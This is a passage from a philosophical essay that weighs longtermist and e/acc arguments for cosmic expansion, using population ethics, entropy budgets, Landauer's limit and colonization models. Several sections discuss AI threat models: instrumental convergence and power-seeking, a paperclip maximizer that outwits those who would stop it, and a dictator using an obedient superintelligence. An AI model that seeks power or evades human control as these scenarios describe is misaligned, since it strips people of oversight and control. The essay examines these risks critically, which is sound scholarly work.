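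The 10 per cent could apply even to what the essays call common-sense utopia, a peaceful and abundant world of a hundred billion people who are free, wonderfully happy and kind to animals. Such a world could fall short by being too small, because a galaxy full of flourishing people could be billions of times more valuable than a flourishing solar system. This is the most demanding form of the welfarist case for expansion. But a vast future can also fall short. Its inhabitants might own digital minds and treat them badly, or they might fill the galaxies with blissful beings who have no friends and learn nothing, which would be a loss if friendship and knowledge are part of a good life. Forethought suggests treating the future's value as the product of many such factors. A future that scored 80 per cent on each of ten factors would be worth only 11 per cent of the best.

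How a civilization expands could permanently settle some of these factors, because the first wave of settlement would claim nearly all the resources that will ever be available. A first-come, first-served rule might leave a few people owning most of the universe, while giving everyone alive an equal share may put much of it in the hands of people who squander it. A civilization could reach Type III on the Kardashev scale under either rule, so the scale can't be used to tell which outcome is better.

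In these essays, MacAskill's percentages are defined by gambles, so a future is worth 10 per cent of the best one if it is as good as a 10 per cent chance of the best future and a 90 per cent chance of extinction. If common-sense utopia scored 10 per cent, we ought to prefer a gamble with slightly better odds of the best future, although it would very probably kill everyone. The essays concede that this view isn't intuitively obvious. They also distinguish what we should hope for from what anyone may choose, since it could be very wrong to take such a risk on other people's behalf. Without that distinction, someone who valued the best futures highly enough could excuse a great deal of recklessness. *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* warns against picturing a low-scoring future as barren, because our own world with all its pain removed might also score very low.

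### Reasons other than welfare

Bostrom says his argument still works if welfare includes meaningful relationships, noble character and the appreciation of beauty, as long as each person's good counts in full regardless of how many other people exist. These additions broaden the account of welfare without departing from welfarism. He goes a little beyond welfare when he allows that diversity might be part of what makes an outcome good.

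In *The Precipice*, Toby Ord adds other reasons for humanity to survive. He argues that we owe it to past generations not to squander what they built and passed down, and that a civilization that gambled with its whole future would lack prudence and patience. He also thinks humanity may matter more if we are alone in the universe, since we might then be the only beings able to tell right from wrong and act on it. Most of these reasons don't get stronger as we settle more stars. A few million careful people on one planet could meet their obligation to past generations and keep moral thought alive.

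MacAskill says that we don't have to maximize the good whatever the means, and that special obligations to people alive now generally favour work on survival. He thinks we have almost no idea what the best futures would be like, so he proposes aiming for "viatopia", a state in which existential risk is very low, many moral views can flourish and people make the big decisions after careful reflection. A society in viatopia might or might not decide to settle the galaxy.

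### People who would not otherwise exist

The person-affecting objection is that no one is worse off if a galaxy of happy people never exists. Greaves and MacAskill grant that the case for preventing extinction may then be much weaker, but they think the risk from AI still supports their conclusion. If a superintelligent system or a dictator who controls one takes over, there may still be an enormous population for billions of years, and what we do now could affect how well those people live. On most person-affecting views, this matters. Greaves and MacAskill set aside the narrower views on which futures with different inhabitants can't be compared, partly because those views give us no basis for preferring one future to another.

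This is a good defence of longtermism, but it gives us no reason to expand. Many people also hold what philosophers call the Asymmetry, the view that we ought to avoid creating bad lives but needn't create good ones. Anyone who applies it strictly will see only a downside in settling a new star system, since some of a trillion people are bound to have bad lives.

A second objection is that adding up welfare is the wrong way to judge a population. Average utilitarians judge it by average welfare instead. Tarsney and Thomas (2020), in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, consider ten billion people who each have a welfare of 1. Someone could either double their welfare or leave it unchanged and create new people with a welfare of 1.5. Creating enough new people produces the higher total, but the average stays below 1.5, whereas doubling everyone's welfare raises it to 2.

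Tarsney and Thomas reply that the average includes more than those ten billion people. Earth has trillions of vertebrates and quintillions of insects at any one time, besides all the creatures that have already died, and there may be others elsewhere. Suppose this background consists of 10¹⁵ animals with an average welfare of zero. Doubling the welfare of the ten billion then raises the overall average by 0.00001, while creating a trillion people with a welfare of 1.5 raises it by about 150 times as much. With a large enough background, an average utilitarian has to reason almost like someone who adds up welfare, except that a new life counts as a gain only if it is better than the background average.

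The proof is sound, but it supports survival more strongly than expansion. Once the settlers greatly outnumber the background population, average welfare is already close to their own, and another galaxy of equally happy people hardly changes it. The background average is also a strange threshold for new lives to meet. If wild animals mostly have bad lives, an average utilitarian could welcome the creation of people whose lives are slightly worse than nothing, because they would still raise the average. The argument would then no longer need Bostrom's condition that the lives be worth living.

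### How long the future will last

Bostrom's figure of ten million years depends on humanity being safe for a billion years once it gets through the present danger. David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, questions this assumption in *High Risk, Low Reward* (2023). He points out that people who think existential risk is high now often expect it to be very low later, and that the astronomical value of reducing it depends on the later risk being that low.

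His simplest model gives humanity the same risk *r* of extinction in every century, so a civilization that survives this century can expect about 1/*r* more. Removing this century's risk completely would avoid a probability *r* of losing those 1/*r* centuries, which is worth *r* × 1/*r* = 1 century in expectation. Making this century safe can therefore add at most the value of one further century, however large the risk.

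At a constant existential risk of 10 per cent per century, a civilization that survives this century can expect to last roughly another thousand years. In Bostrom's trade-off, a percentage point of safety would then be worth a delay of about ten years rather than ten million.

Longtermists usually answer that the present is a "time of perils", Carl Sagan's phrase for a dangerous period that a civilization may outlive. On this view, we gained the power to destroy ourselves before we had the wisdom or institutions to control it, but the risk could fall steeply later. Spreading to other stars could also reduce the risk, since no asteroid or epidemic would strike a thousand star systems at once. But a hostile AI might follow us between systems, so expansion offers little protection against the danger that worries longtermists most.

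They don't have to be confident that the risk will fall. Even a 1 per cent chance that it drops to one in a million per century adds 10,000 centuries to the expected future. Wilkinson, in *How to neglect the long term*, finds a 2023 reply to Thorstad by the philosopher Richard Chappell persuasive. But nobody has much evidence for the 1 per cent figure, and almost all the value of the future depends on it.

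### Whether AI will seek power

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, also challenges the part of the longtermist case that it relies on most, the danger from AI. A common argument for that danger starts from instrumental convergence, the idea that power helps with almost any goal, so AI systems with very different goals would all seek it.

Thorstad accepts that power is useful for many goals, but he argues that it doesn't follow that agents with those goals will pursue it, let alone so far as to permanently disempower humanity. Money would help him with many of his goals, he writes, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. Someone who predicts a catastrophe has to show that AI systems will almost entirely lack such scruples. He thinks the familiar examples of AI systems that learn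 the wrong goal, such as a program that collected keys when it should have opened chests, mostly involve very simple systems and fall far short of showing this.

Thorstad also examines a theorem by Alexander Turner and colleagues. They imagine an agent that can either shut down or reach several other outcomes. If we shuffle the values it places on the outcomes, most shufflings lead it to stay switched on, because that keeps more outcomes within reach. Thorstad objects that we can learn little about an agent that has learned its values by counting the possible shufflings. There are many ways to harm an old lady crossing the road and few ways to help her, but there is little risk that a decent person has come to prefer one of the harmful ones.

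In his second objection, he imagines also giving the agent the option of entering "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that it can never leave. By the theorem's logic, most agents would go there and stay, so adding Dreamland would be an easy way to make them safe. But if a clever agent would see that all these states are much the same, then counting options is not a good way to predict its behaviour.

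This is a strong criticism of the theorem as a forecast. His evidence that present systems have the necessary scruples is weaker. He told GPT-4o, a language model he calls far from the best, to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer quickly, and asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up its research. It answered no and gave sensible moral reasons. But a model's answer to a question about a harmful plan is poor evidence of what an agent will do halfway through a long task, when a forbidden shortcut would help it succeed.

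Thorstad also leaves untouched one of Greaves and MacAskill's two worries about AI, that a dictator could use an obedient superintelligence to crush all opposition and entrench his ideology for as long as civilization lasts. This could happen even if the AI didn't want power itself.

Refuting an argument for a risk does not show that the risk is tiny. If 10¹⁴ people are still to come and the other assumptions hold, AI safety remains a better use of money than malaria nets unless the chance of an AI catastrophe this century is below one in four million. Thorstad has not tried to show that the chance is anywhere near that low. His two objections are stronger together. If extinction risk stays at 10 per cent per century and each century has 10 billion lives, then $100 spent on AI safety gains about 0.1 lives instead of 100, and 0.1 is only four times what the same money achieves through malaria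 nets. A moderate doubt about whether AI will seek power could then make malaria nets the better use of money. Thorstad thinks such doubts make work on poverty, global health and climate change relatively more attractive, and he does not conclude that AI should be built faster.

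## Black holes and stored energy: futures scored by entropy and by welfare

Bostrom would score a future by the worthwhile lives in it, and someone who took the e/acc notes literally would score it by the entropy it produces. The two scores often rise together, since a city supports more people than an empty plain and gives off more heat. But living things produce hardly any of the universe's entropy, so in larger cases the scores no longer rise together.

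### Where the universe keeps its entropy

Egan and Lineweaver (2009), in *A Larger Estimate of the Entropy of the Universe*, added up the entropy of the observable universe. Their main figures, in units of Boltzmann's constant *k*, are:

| Component | Entropy |
|---|---|
| Supermassive black holes at the centres of galaxies | 3 × 10¹⁰⁴ *k* |
| Black holes left by dead stars | 6 × 10⁹⁷ *k* |
| Radiation left over from the Big Bang | 5 × 10⁸⁹ *k* |
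| Neutrinos left over from the Big Bang | 5 × 10⁸⁹ *k* |
| Gas between stars and galaxies | 7 × 10⁸¹ *k* |
| Stars | 1 × 10⁸¹ *k* |

The table has no row for life because life's contribution is too small. Even if we credit living things with the entropy from all the sunlight the Earth has absorbed in 4.5 billion years, including what fell on bare rock, they would have produced only about 5 × 10⁵⁴ *k*. *A New Census of the Universe's Entropy* (Profumo, Colombo-Murphy and colleagues, 2024) repeated the count with newer data and got nearly the same figure for the leftover radiation.

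The cosmic event horizon is by far the largest possible entry in the entropy budget. Because the universe's expansion is accelerating, light that sets out today from beyond this horizon will never reach us. Gary Gibbons and Stephen Hawking argued in 1977 that the horizon has an entropy proportional to its area. Egan and Lineweaver put it at 2.6 × 10¹²² *k*, and Profumo and colleagues at 3.0 × 10¹²² *k*. It is an odd entry because every observer has a different horizon, and there may be none at all if the dark energy driving the acceleration fades. Egan and Lineweaver keep it in a separate budget.

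Black holes dominate the entropy budget because they are cold. Heat *Q* that ends up at temperature *T* adds *Q*/*T* of entropy, so a joule of heat produces more entropy in a colder place. *How greedy is the Universe?* (Izaurieta, Quinzacara and Valdivia, 2026) compares black holes with starlight about ten billion years ago, when both were near their peak. Black holes were taking in slightly less energy than stars were radiating. But much of the starlight ended up in dust at about 35 kelvin, while a black hole of 100 million solar masses has a temperature of 6 × 10⁻¹⁶ kelvin. A joule that fell into such a black hole therefore produced nearly 60 million billion times as much entropy as a joule absorbed by the dust.

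This is awkward for anyone who treats energy use and entropy production as the same goal. The Kardashev scale measures power in watts, and the stars scored slightly higher on that measure.

### A galactic civilization and two black holes

Suppose a civilization captures the light of 100 billion stars like the Sun. At 4 × 10²⁶ watts each, that is 4 × 10³⁷ watts, comfortably past Type III. The civilization uses all of it and then gets rid of it as heat at 2.7 kelvin, the temperature of the background radiation that fills space. This assumption is generous, because radiating so much heat at so low a temperature would take a radiator nearly ten times the size of both faces of the Milky Way's disc. The entropy it produces every second is

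(4 × 10³⁷ J) / (2.7 K) ≈ 1.5 × 10³⁷ J/K ≈ 1.1 × 10⁶⁰ *k*.

Now take two black holes, each with three times the mass of the Sun, that spiral together and merge. The entropy of a black hole that isn't spinning is

*S* = 4π*GkM*²/*ħc*,

where *M* is its mass, *G* is the gravitational constant, *ħ* is the reduced Planck constant and *c* is the speed of light. For one solar mass this comes to 1.05 × 10⁷⁷ *k*. Because entropy grows with the *square* of the mass, one large hole has more of it than two small ones:

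- before the merger, 2 × 3² × 1.05 × 10⁷⁷ *k* ≈ 1.9 × 10⁷⁸ *k*
- after the merger, 6² × 1.05 × 10⁷⁷ *k* ≈ 3.8 × 10⁷⁸ *k*

The gain is 1.9 × 10⁷⁸ *k*. At 1.1 × 10⁶⁰ *k* per second, the civilization would need about 55 billion years to match it, or four times the present age of the universe.

A real merger gains somewhat less entropy, because about 5 per cent of the mass escapes as gravitational waves and the new hole spins, which makes its horizon smaller. Together these reduce the gain to about 1.1 × 10⁷⁸ *k*, but the civilization would still need more than 30 billion years.

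If entropy has final value, this one collision does more good than everything the inhabitants of the galaxy could achieve before most of their stars burned out, even if nobody ever knows about it. A defender could reply that civilization is still useful because intelligent beings could steer black holes into one another. But the best thing they could do for entropy would be to drop the whole galaxy, including their own stars, planets and people, into a single black hole. With 100 billion solar masses, that hole would have an entropy of about 10⁹⁹ *k*, which the civilization would otherwise need some 3 × 10³¹ years to produce.

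Black holes contribute little to the universe's entropy if the cosmic event horizon is counted too. Izaurieta and colleagues estimate that the expansion of the universe alone adds about 5 × 10¹¹¹ *k* to the horizon's entropy each year, more than ten million times the entropy of all the supermassive black holes combined. They point out that the universe's supposed goal would then be expansion if we count the horizon and collapse if we don't, and they conclude that a goal that depends on this choice can't be a robust physical principle.

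The other three readings of e/acc avoid this result. Someone who values intelligence or consciousness can say that the merger achieves nothing, because it creates no minds. Someone who treats entropy production as a sign that a civilization is thriving can say that the sign is wrong here, though it is so wrong that they would be better off using a different one. And someone who only predicts which cultures will survive doesn't have to approve of black holes. Verdon's more recent emphasis on persistence also avoids it, but only if it is a civilization that has to persist, since a supermassive black hole should last for something like 10¹⁰² years.

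### Producing entropy fastest and producing the most

Anyone who wants entropy also has to decide whether they want it soon or want as much as possible in the end. Izaurieta and colleagues illustrate the difference with a cloud of gas of 100,000 solar masses in the early universe. If the gas can cool, it breaks up into stars. If something prevents it from cooling efficiently, the whole cloud can collapse into one black hole. Cooling is more dissipative at first, but over 10 billion years the stars produce only about 3 × 10⁷⁰ *k* of entropy, while the black hole would have produced 10⁸⁷ *k*.

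Gas nearly always forms stars. The paper compares this to a greedy algorithm, a procedure that takes the best available step at each stage without checking where the steps lead. For example, a hiker who always walks uphill will stop at the top of the nearest hill, even if there is a mountain across the valley.

The universe hasn't produced entropy as fast as it could have, either. Izaurieta and colleagues calculated how fast early black holes could have grown if every suitable cloud had fed a single hole as quickly as gravity and gas physics allow. Over roughly the first billion and a half years, actual entropy production was between a ten-millionth and a ten-thousandth of that limit. Production peaked eight to ten billion years ago and has been falling since. Astronomers still disagree about the masses of the earliest black holes, which could change the estimate by a factor of ten or a hundred,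 but production would still be far below the limit.

This is a problem for the forecast in the e/acc notes as well as for the value judgement. The second law allowed entropy to increase much faster than it did, but the rate depended on how gas cools and collapses. Izaurieta and colleagues also reject applying England's theory here. A gas cloud held together by its own gravity has no heat bath of the kind the theory needs, and random fluctuations don't turn clouds of stars into black holes and back.

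### What a joule can do for a mind

A welfarist asks how many good lives the same energy could support. Entropy doesn't help answer this, because a joule that ends up as heat in the same room produces the same entropy whatever it powered first, as with the fan heater and the rack of computers.

For minds that run on computers, physics does set a minimum price for one kind of operation. In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, argued that erasing one bit of information must release at least

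*E* = *kT* ln 2

of heat. To erase a bit is to reset a memory cell to 0 when it could have held either 0 or 1. The cell goes from two possible states to one, so its entropy falls by *k* ln 2. By the second law, the entropy of something else has to rise by at least as much, and if the cell's surroundings are at temperature *T*, that takes *kT* ln 2 of heat.

| Temperature | Minimum heat per erased bit | Bits a joule can erase |
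|---|---|---|
| 300 kelvin (a warm room) | 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules | 3.5 × 10²⁰ |
| 3 kelvin (roughly deep space today) | 2.9 × 10⁻²³ joules | 3.5 × 10²² |

Bostrom's figure for a human brain is 10¹⁷ operations per second. If each operation erased one bit, a century of thought would erase about 3 × 10²⁶ bits. At the Landauer limit, this would take about 900,000 joules at room temperature and a hundredth of that at 3 kelvin. A real brain, at 20 watts, uses about 60 billion joules in a century.

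Nobody knows how to build such a computer, or whether a mind on it would feel anything. But if it could support good lives, a welfarist would have a very strong reason to want efficient machines. A machine working at the limit would support a thousand times as much thinking per joule as one that needs a thousand times as much energy per bit, yet at the same temperature both would produce the same entropy per joule.

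Computers can in principle avoid most of this energy use. A *reversible* computer never discards information, so it could run its calculations backwards and doesn't have to use energy for erasure at each step. But every real machine makes errors, and correcting them eventually requires erasing bits. Temperature therefore still seems to matter when the supply of energy is finite, and the universe is getting colder.

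### Saving energy for a colder universe

The physicist Freeman Dyson's 1979 paper *Time without end* concludes that life could go on forever with a finite store of energy, if living things could adapt to lower and lower temperatures by slowing down. They would hibernate most of the time. Suppose they use half their remaining energy each time they wake, then sleep until the temperature has halved. They have half as much energy to use each time, but each thought takes half as much, so every waking period contains as many thoughts as the last, and the cycle can repeat forever.

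Dyson's scheme requires the temperature to keep falling. Nineteen years after he proposed it, astronomers found that the expansion of the universe is accelerating. If the acceleration continues, the cosmic event horizon will give off extremely faint radiation that keeps everything above about 2.7 × 10⁻³⁰ kelvin. Starting from 3 kelvin, Dyson's sleepers could halve their temperature only about a hundred times before reaching that limit. After that, each thought uses at least a fixed amount of energy, and the energy eventually runs out.

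A hundred halvings are still worth a great deal. Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017), in *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, argue that a civilization could do about 10³⁰ times as much computing with the same energy if it waited some 1.4 trillion years for the universe to cool. By their reckoning, the mass of the Earth alone, turned into energy at that point, would power more computation than burning the whole observable universe today. They suggest that this could be why we see no aliens. Advanced civilizations might have gathered their resources long ago and gone to sleep until the universe is colder. (Zoologists call sleeping through a hot season "aestivation".)

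They also recommend spending the energy slowly, because a civilization that uses a lot of power warms itself up. When its own heat determines its temperature, using a fixed store of energy 10,000 times as slowly allows ten times as many bit erasures. In what they consider a more realistic version, a civilization the size of a supercluster of galaxies would run at 10⁻⁸ kelvin on about 10¹⁰ watts, the output of a large power station. It would score 0.4 on the Kardashev scale by Sagan's formula, below humanity's present 0.73, but would eventually erase some 10⁹³ bits.

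Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019), in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, say that this argument is wrong about where the entropy has to go. The second law requires the entropy of an erased bit to go somewhere, but it doesn't have to go into the background radiation. Anything out of equilibrium can absorb it, using one bit of negentropy for each bit erased, whatever the temperature of the sky.

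For example, take two blocks of metal that each need 1,000 joules to warm by one kelvin. One is at 400 kelvin and the other at 200. An engine can run on the heat flowing between them and power a machine that erases bits, pushing their entropy into the colder block. No energy leaves the blocks, so they both end up at 300 kelvin, and their combined entropy has risen by

1,000 × ln[300²/(400 × 200)] ≈ 118 J/K.

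That is enough to erase about 1.2 × 10²⁵ bits, and the calculation doesn't involve the temperature of the universe. If someone pushed the blocks together instead, the blocks would also end up at 300 kelvin with the same rise in entropy, but no bits would be erased.

Today's universe is full of such differences, for instance between hot stars and cold planets. Bennett and colleagues conclude that waiting for a colder sky helps a civilization only once it controls all the matter it can reach and has brought all of it to the same temperature. Sandberg confirmed to them that they had summarized his argument fairly, and they seem right that the factor of 10³⁰ applies to the last stage of a civilization's life, when it has used up everything else, and gives it no reason to sleep now.

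That last stage also separates the person who wants entropy soon from the one who wants the most of it. Suppose all that is left is a rock at 30 kelvin with heat capacity *C*. If it cools to the temperature *T* of the sky, the total entropy rises by

*C*[30/*T* − 1 − ln(30/*T*)].

With the sky at 3 kelvin, this is 6.7*C*. From then on the rock cools along with the sky and produces almost no more entropy. If someone insulates the rock until the sky has fallen to 0.03 kelvin, this becomes 992*C*, nearly 150 times as much. Someone who wanted the most entropy would therefore insulate the rock, though leaving it bare would produce entropy sooner. A welfarist who wanted as much thinking as possible would also insulate it, but only the welfarist would have a reason to build an engine that erases bits as the rock cools. Insulation helps the welfarist because, as Bennett and colleagues show, the same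 expression divided by *k* ln 2 gives the number of bits an ideal engine could erase during the cooling.

The dispute about waiting does not weaken the case for early expansion. Sandberg and colleagues expect civilizations to gather matter before they sleep, because the expansion of the universe is carrying other galaxies out of reach. Bennett and colleagues think the cooling sky is another reason to control as much as possible, because heat that leaks into it uncontrolled is lost. But the wasted starlight that troubled Bostrom may be a smaller loss than it looks, because a typical star radiates only about 0.07 per cent of its mass as energy over its lifetime. A civilization that could convert the rest into energy would have lost very little by arriving late.

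### Energy put to use

E/acc's best reply is that it has always valued energy that something puts to use, rather than heat as such. Nothing uses the energy that disappears when black holes merge. *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* supports this reading, since it describes living matter as extracting "energy and utility", not energy alone. On this view, the galactic civilization easily scores higher than the black holes, and running the engine between the two blocks is better than letting them touch.

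This reply deals with the black holes, but it requires a definition of use. Physicists have a precise concept of work, but it is far too broad for this purpose, since a motor that repeatedly lifts and drops a stone for a billion years does a great deal of work.

Self-preservation and copying are closer to what the notes describe, but bacteria do both extremely well. This standard would give us no reason to prefer a galaxy of cities to a galaxy covered in bacterial film that ran on the same starlight. If the number of copies counted, the bacterial galaxy would rank higher.

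Someone who builds AI chips might prefer to count computation, because Landauer's limit connects energy to information exactly. The limit is the minimum energy needed to erase a bit, and it depends only on the temperature and a constant, not on what the bit recorded. A computer that repeatedly fills its memory with random digits and wipes it can therefore erase as many bits per joule as one that runs a million happy minds.

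Once we have chosen a purpose, we can still use physics to work out which of two machines will do the same job with less energy, or how long a supply will last. Neither side in the argument about waiting had to decide what the energy was for. Sandberg and colleagues give happiness and knowledge as possible aims, and Bennett and colleagues say their conclusion applies equally to a civilization that wants to make galaxy-sized works of art.

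An e/acc supporter can also choose a purpose, as Ostwald had to when he told people to put energy to use. Verdon's preference for more intelligence per watt could serve as that purpose, and it ranks the random digits below the minds. But this preference is a judgement about what is worth having, and a welfarist would still ask whether the intelligence made anyone's life go well.

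## Machines that spread without experience

Intelligence could spread across the galaxy without making anyone's life go well, because the machines might feel nothing. Suppose AI systems displace people and use the light of 100 billion stars. These machines could be happy, they could be equally clever and busy but have no experiences, or they could suffer as intensely as the happy machines enjoy themselves. In the table, the future with happy machines scores 1 on each standard, and the other scores are relative to it.

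| Standard | Happy machines | Machines that feel nothing | Suffering machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy used | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Intelligence | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Consciousness | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Total welfare | 1 | 0 | −1 |

Entropy would get the same scores as energy, and so would persistence, Verdon's more recent standard, if the three galaxies lasted equally long. The row for consciousness gives a galaxy in torment the same score as a galaxy in bliss. Someone who wants to spread consciousness to the stars therefore has to add that the conscious lives there should be pleasant, which means relying on welfare. A person who accepts the Asymmetry would change the bottom row to 0, 0 and −1, and would have no reason to hope for any of these futures.

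### How experience could drop out of an economy

Bostrom described one route to a galaxy of machines without experience in *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004). He imagines that people can copy their minds into computers and buy individual mental skills from specialist suppliers. An uploaded accountant might stop doing arithmetic because a bought program does it faster, then hire other programs to write her letters and eventually to make her decisions. People who insist on doing their own thinking do it as a hobby and earn less. Competition could end in an economy of specialist programs that trade with one another, none of them enough of a mind to feel anything. Bostrom allowed that something like a human mind might prove most efficient, but he saw no firm reason to expect it.

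In his other scenario the workers stay conscious, but play, art and friendship no longer give them an advantage. Life becomes endless drudgery to improve the eighth decimal place of some measure of output. In *Superintelligence* (2014) he returned to the case without consciousness. He described a society richer and more intricate than anything on Earth today, but with nobody there to benefit, and compared it to Disneyland without children.

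His more famous example, the paperclip maximizer, is an AI whose only goal is to make as many paper clips as possible. It outwits everyone who might stop it and turns the Earth, then more and more of space, into paper clips and machines for making them.

Unlike the paperclip story, the outsourcing story doesn't require an AI with a bad goal that defies its makers. Every program does what its customer asked, and every purchase makes sense to the buyer. This could happen under the free-market policy that Verdon and bayeslord recommend. Bostrom thought that under some conditions only a globally coordinated policy could prevent it. He used the word "singleton" for a world with a single decision-maker at the top, such as a world democracy or a dominant AI. That decision-maker could change what competition rewards. E/acc's founders regard that kind of central control as the main danger.

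### Whether unconscious machines would lose

*Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* replies with a one-sentence assurance that "zombie" intelligences would be at a "thermodynamic/evolutionary disadvantage", but it does not say what the disadvantage is.

In philosophy, a zombie is an imaginary creature that is physically identical to a person and behaves the same way, but feels nothing. It could not be at a disadvantage, because it would do everything its conscious twin did. So "zombies" in the notes must refer to machines that lack experience because they work differently inside. Even then, the reply fits awkwardly with the earlier claim that consciousness appears once intelligence passes some threshold of scale, because if scale were enough, there would be no highly intelligent zombies.

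The reply works only if consciousness does a useful job that no unconscious mechanism can do as efficiently, and if competition among machines still rewards that job. Evolution gave us consciousness, but engineers may use something else, just as they built airliners that fly without flapping their wings.

Some evidence from people favours the first condition. Patients with blindsight have lost the visual cortex for part or all of their field of view. They say they see nothing there, but can guess where an object is when pressed. In 2008 Beatrice de Gelder and colleagues reported that one such patient, blind across his whole visual field, walked down a cluttered corridor without hitting anything. But these patients rarely use such information unless someone prompts them. Perhaps conscious sight lets people act on what they see without being asked, or perhaps the damage that removes the experience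 also removes the brain machinery needed to act unprompted, in which case the experience may do nothing.

The main scientific theories disagree about this.

*Global workspace theory*, which Bernard Baars proposed and Stanislas Dehaene developed, is the theory most helpful to e/acc. It holds that the brain has many specialized processes that compete for access to a small shared workspace, which broadcasts the winner's information to all the others. On this theory, the broadcast is consciousness, and it lets us combine skills in new situations. An AI that needed such a workspace would therefore be conscious. But the workspace is small because brains have limited capacity, and programs that can send one another anything at any time may not need to share a small workspace.

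According to *higher-order theories*, a mental state is conscious when the person in that state represents herself as being in it. A machine could well benefit from checking its own states. But David Rosenthal, the philosopher most closely associated with these theories, argued in 2008 that consciousness adds little to what a thought can do.

Giulio Tononi's *integrated information theory* identifies consciousness with the degree to which a system's parts constrain one another as a whole. Larissa Albantakis and colleagues found some support for the notes in 2014, when they let simulated creatures with tiny brains evolve to catch or dodge falling blocks. Harder versions of the game tended to produce more integrated brains, because an integrated brain can do more with few parts. However, the theory implies that a circuit without feedback loops has no consciousness, even though such a circuit,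 given enough parts, can compute the same results over any fixed stretch of time. Ordinary computer chips score close to zero whatever program they run, so if Tononi is right, machines without experience could fill the galaxy simply because those chips are cheap.

The neuroscientist Anil Seth argued in 2025 that consciousness probably depends on being alive, so he too would expect very capable machines to feel nothing. In a large test published in Nature that year, researchers recorded the brain activity of 256 people as they looked at images. The results contradicted some predictions of both the workspace theory and Tononi's. None of these theories is established well enough to justify e/acc's reassurance, and only the workspace theory gives it much support.

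It is uncertain whether current AI systems have experiences. In 2023, Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and colleagues drew up 14 indicators of consciousness from the leading theories. They judged that no AI system at the time was a strong candidate for consciousness, but saw no obvious technical barrier to building one that was. They refined the method in a journal article in 2025. In October 2025, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic reported an experiment in which researchers inserted the pattern for a concept into the internal activity of Claude, the company's AI model. The best versions noticed and named the concept about 20 per cent of the time. This is a modest kind of self-monitoring, and Lindsey did not take it as evidence that the model feels anything. In its constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, Anthropic describes the model's moral status as deeply uncertain.

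If these systems aren't conscious, companies are already spending enormous sums on machines without experience, and the disadvantage predicted in the notes has yet to appear. A defender of the notes would have to say it will appear later, on harder tasks. If the systems are conscious, the notes may be right, but somebody urgently needs to find out whether the systems are suffering. The philosopher Tom McClelland argued in 2025 that we may never be able to tell whether a machine is conscious, because all our evidence about consciousness comes from living things and we don't know how much of it applies to machines.

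### Selection at the frontier

In *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998), the economist Robin Hanson worked out which behavior competition would favor in interstellar colonization. He wanted to replace astronomers' hunches about aliens with a model, and was not concerned with consciousness.

In the model, colonists land at a star, build up their industry and launch "seeds" towards other stars. Many seeds are lost on the way. Colonies have differing values and decide for themselves, and nobody can enforce a claim to an empty star, so it goes to whoever arrives first. After enough generations the leading edge consists of colonists whose ancestors kept moving as fast as possible. Their behaviour solves the problem

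maximize *x*/*T*, subject to *N* ≥ *A*,

where *x* is the distance of each hop, *T* is the time from one landing to the next, *N* is the number of seeds a colony launches and *A* is the number it must launch for one to survive on average.

For example, suppose that each hop is 100 light years and takes 125 years, and that only one seed in 256 survives. A new colony can build one seed immediately, and its capacity doubles every decade. If it waits a century, it can launch 1,024 seeds and expect four daughter colonies. A rival that launches after 80 years can send only 256 seeds and expect one daughter colony, but its descendants advance at 0.49 times the speed of light instead of 0.44. After 10,000 years they are about 430 light years ahead. At Hanson's leading edge, an average of just one seed per colony survives, because any colony that could expect two surviving daughters could have launched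 sooner.

The same reasoning strongly favors tougher seeds. Suppose one plain seed in a trillion survives a trip. A tougher design that halves the risk per light year raises that to one in a million, and halving the risk again raises it to one in a thousand. A colony would therefore give up a great deal for better shielding, and nothing in the model protects art, happiness or experience if they slow the colony even slightly.

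A race to spread doesn't guarantee high energy use either. Hanson compares the colonists to a wildfire that burns the kindling and leaves the slow-burning trunks. Surrounding a star to collect most of its light might take too long to be worthwhile, so the fastest spreaders would strip what they could use quickly and move on. Hanson was partly trying to explain why astronomers see so much unused starlight. If he is right, the race could leave behind a galaxy that ranks low even on the Kardashev scale.

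The result depends on colonists making many short hops. At 100 light years per hop, they need about a thousand generations to cross the Milky Way, which gives selection many chances to act. *Space races*, a study of how fast a civilization could settle the universe, points out that long-range colonization involves few generations, so competition might lead to different strategies. In Hanson's *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* (2008), the outcome depends on how strongly our descendants coordinate during a crucial era. That is close to Bostrom's view in 2004, although nobody coordinates in the 1998 model.

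Without coordinating with their rivals, colonists who care about welfare can also race as hard as anyone until no new galaxies are within reach, then use what they have gained to support good lives. Instructions for doing this later would take up very little of a probe's memory. If they slowed the probe by one part in a billion, it would fall 10 light years behind over a journey of 10 billion, which is trivial compared with the ordinary accidents of travel. The race is also too short for this handicap to build up, because the expansion of the universe puts distant galaxies out of reach. The plan requires great patience, which is easier to build into a machine than to get from voters. It fails if colonists must still devote all their resources to defence after the race.

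The race might also have a single winner. In July 2026 roon, a pseudonymous OpenAI employee, told Verdon that physics does not rule out one replicator taking nearly everything. Verdon's version of Fisher's theorem supports this. In the economy that starts evenly split between firms growing at 1 per cent a year and firms growing at 5 per cent, the faster firms make up about 98 per cent of the economy after a century. By then the variance in growth rates has fallen to about 8 per cent of its starting value. Selection reduces the variety that Verdon wants to preserve, unless new variety keeps being added.

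Verdon could argue that variety would survive by citing the notes' claim that adaptive systems outperform static ones. A uniform crop, for example, can be wiped out by one disease. Distance would also favor variety, because a signal takes about 100,000 years to cross the Milky Way, and copies that far apart might drift into rivals. But machines can resist drift far better than organisms can. If each stored bit has a one-in-a-million chance of flipping between checks, keeping three copies and taking the majority value cuts the chance of an error to about three in a trillion. A clever replicator could also test new designs in simulation without releasing competitors. So variety may survive, but neither thermodynamics nor Fisher's theorem guarantees it. If one replicator did take nearly everything, the scores in the table would depend entirely on what that replicator was like.

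### Whether a machine can keep its goal

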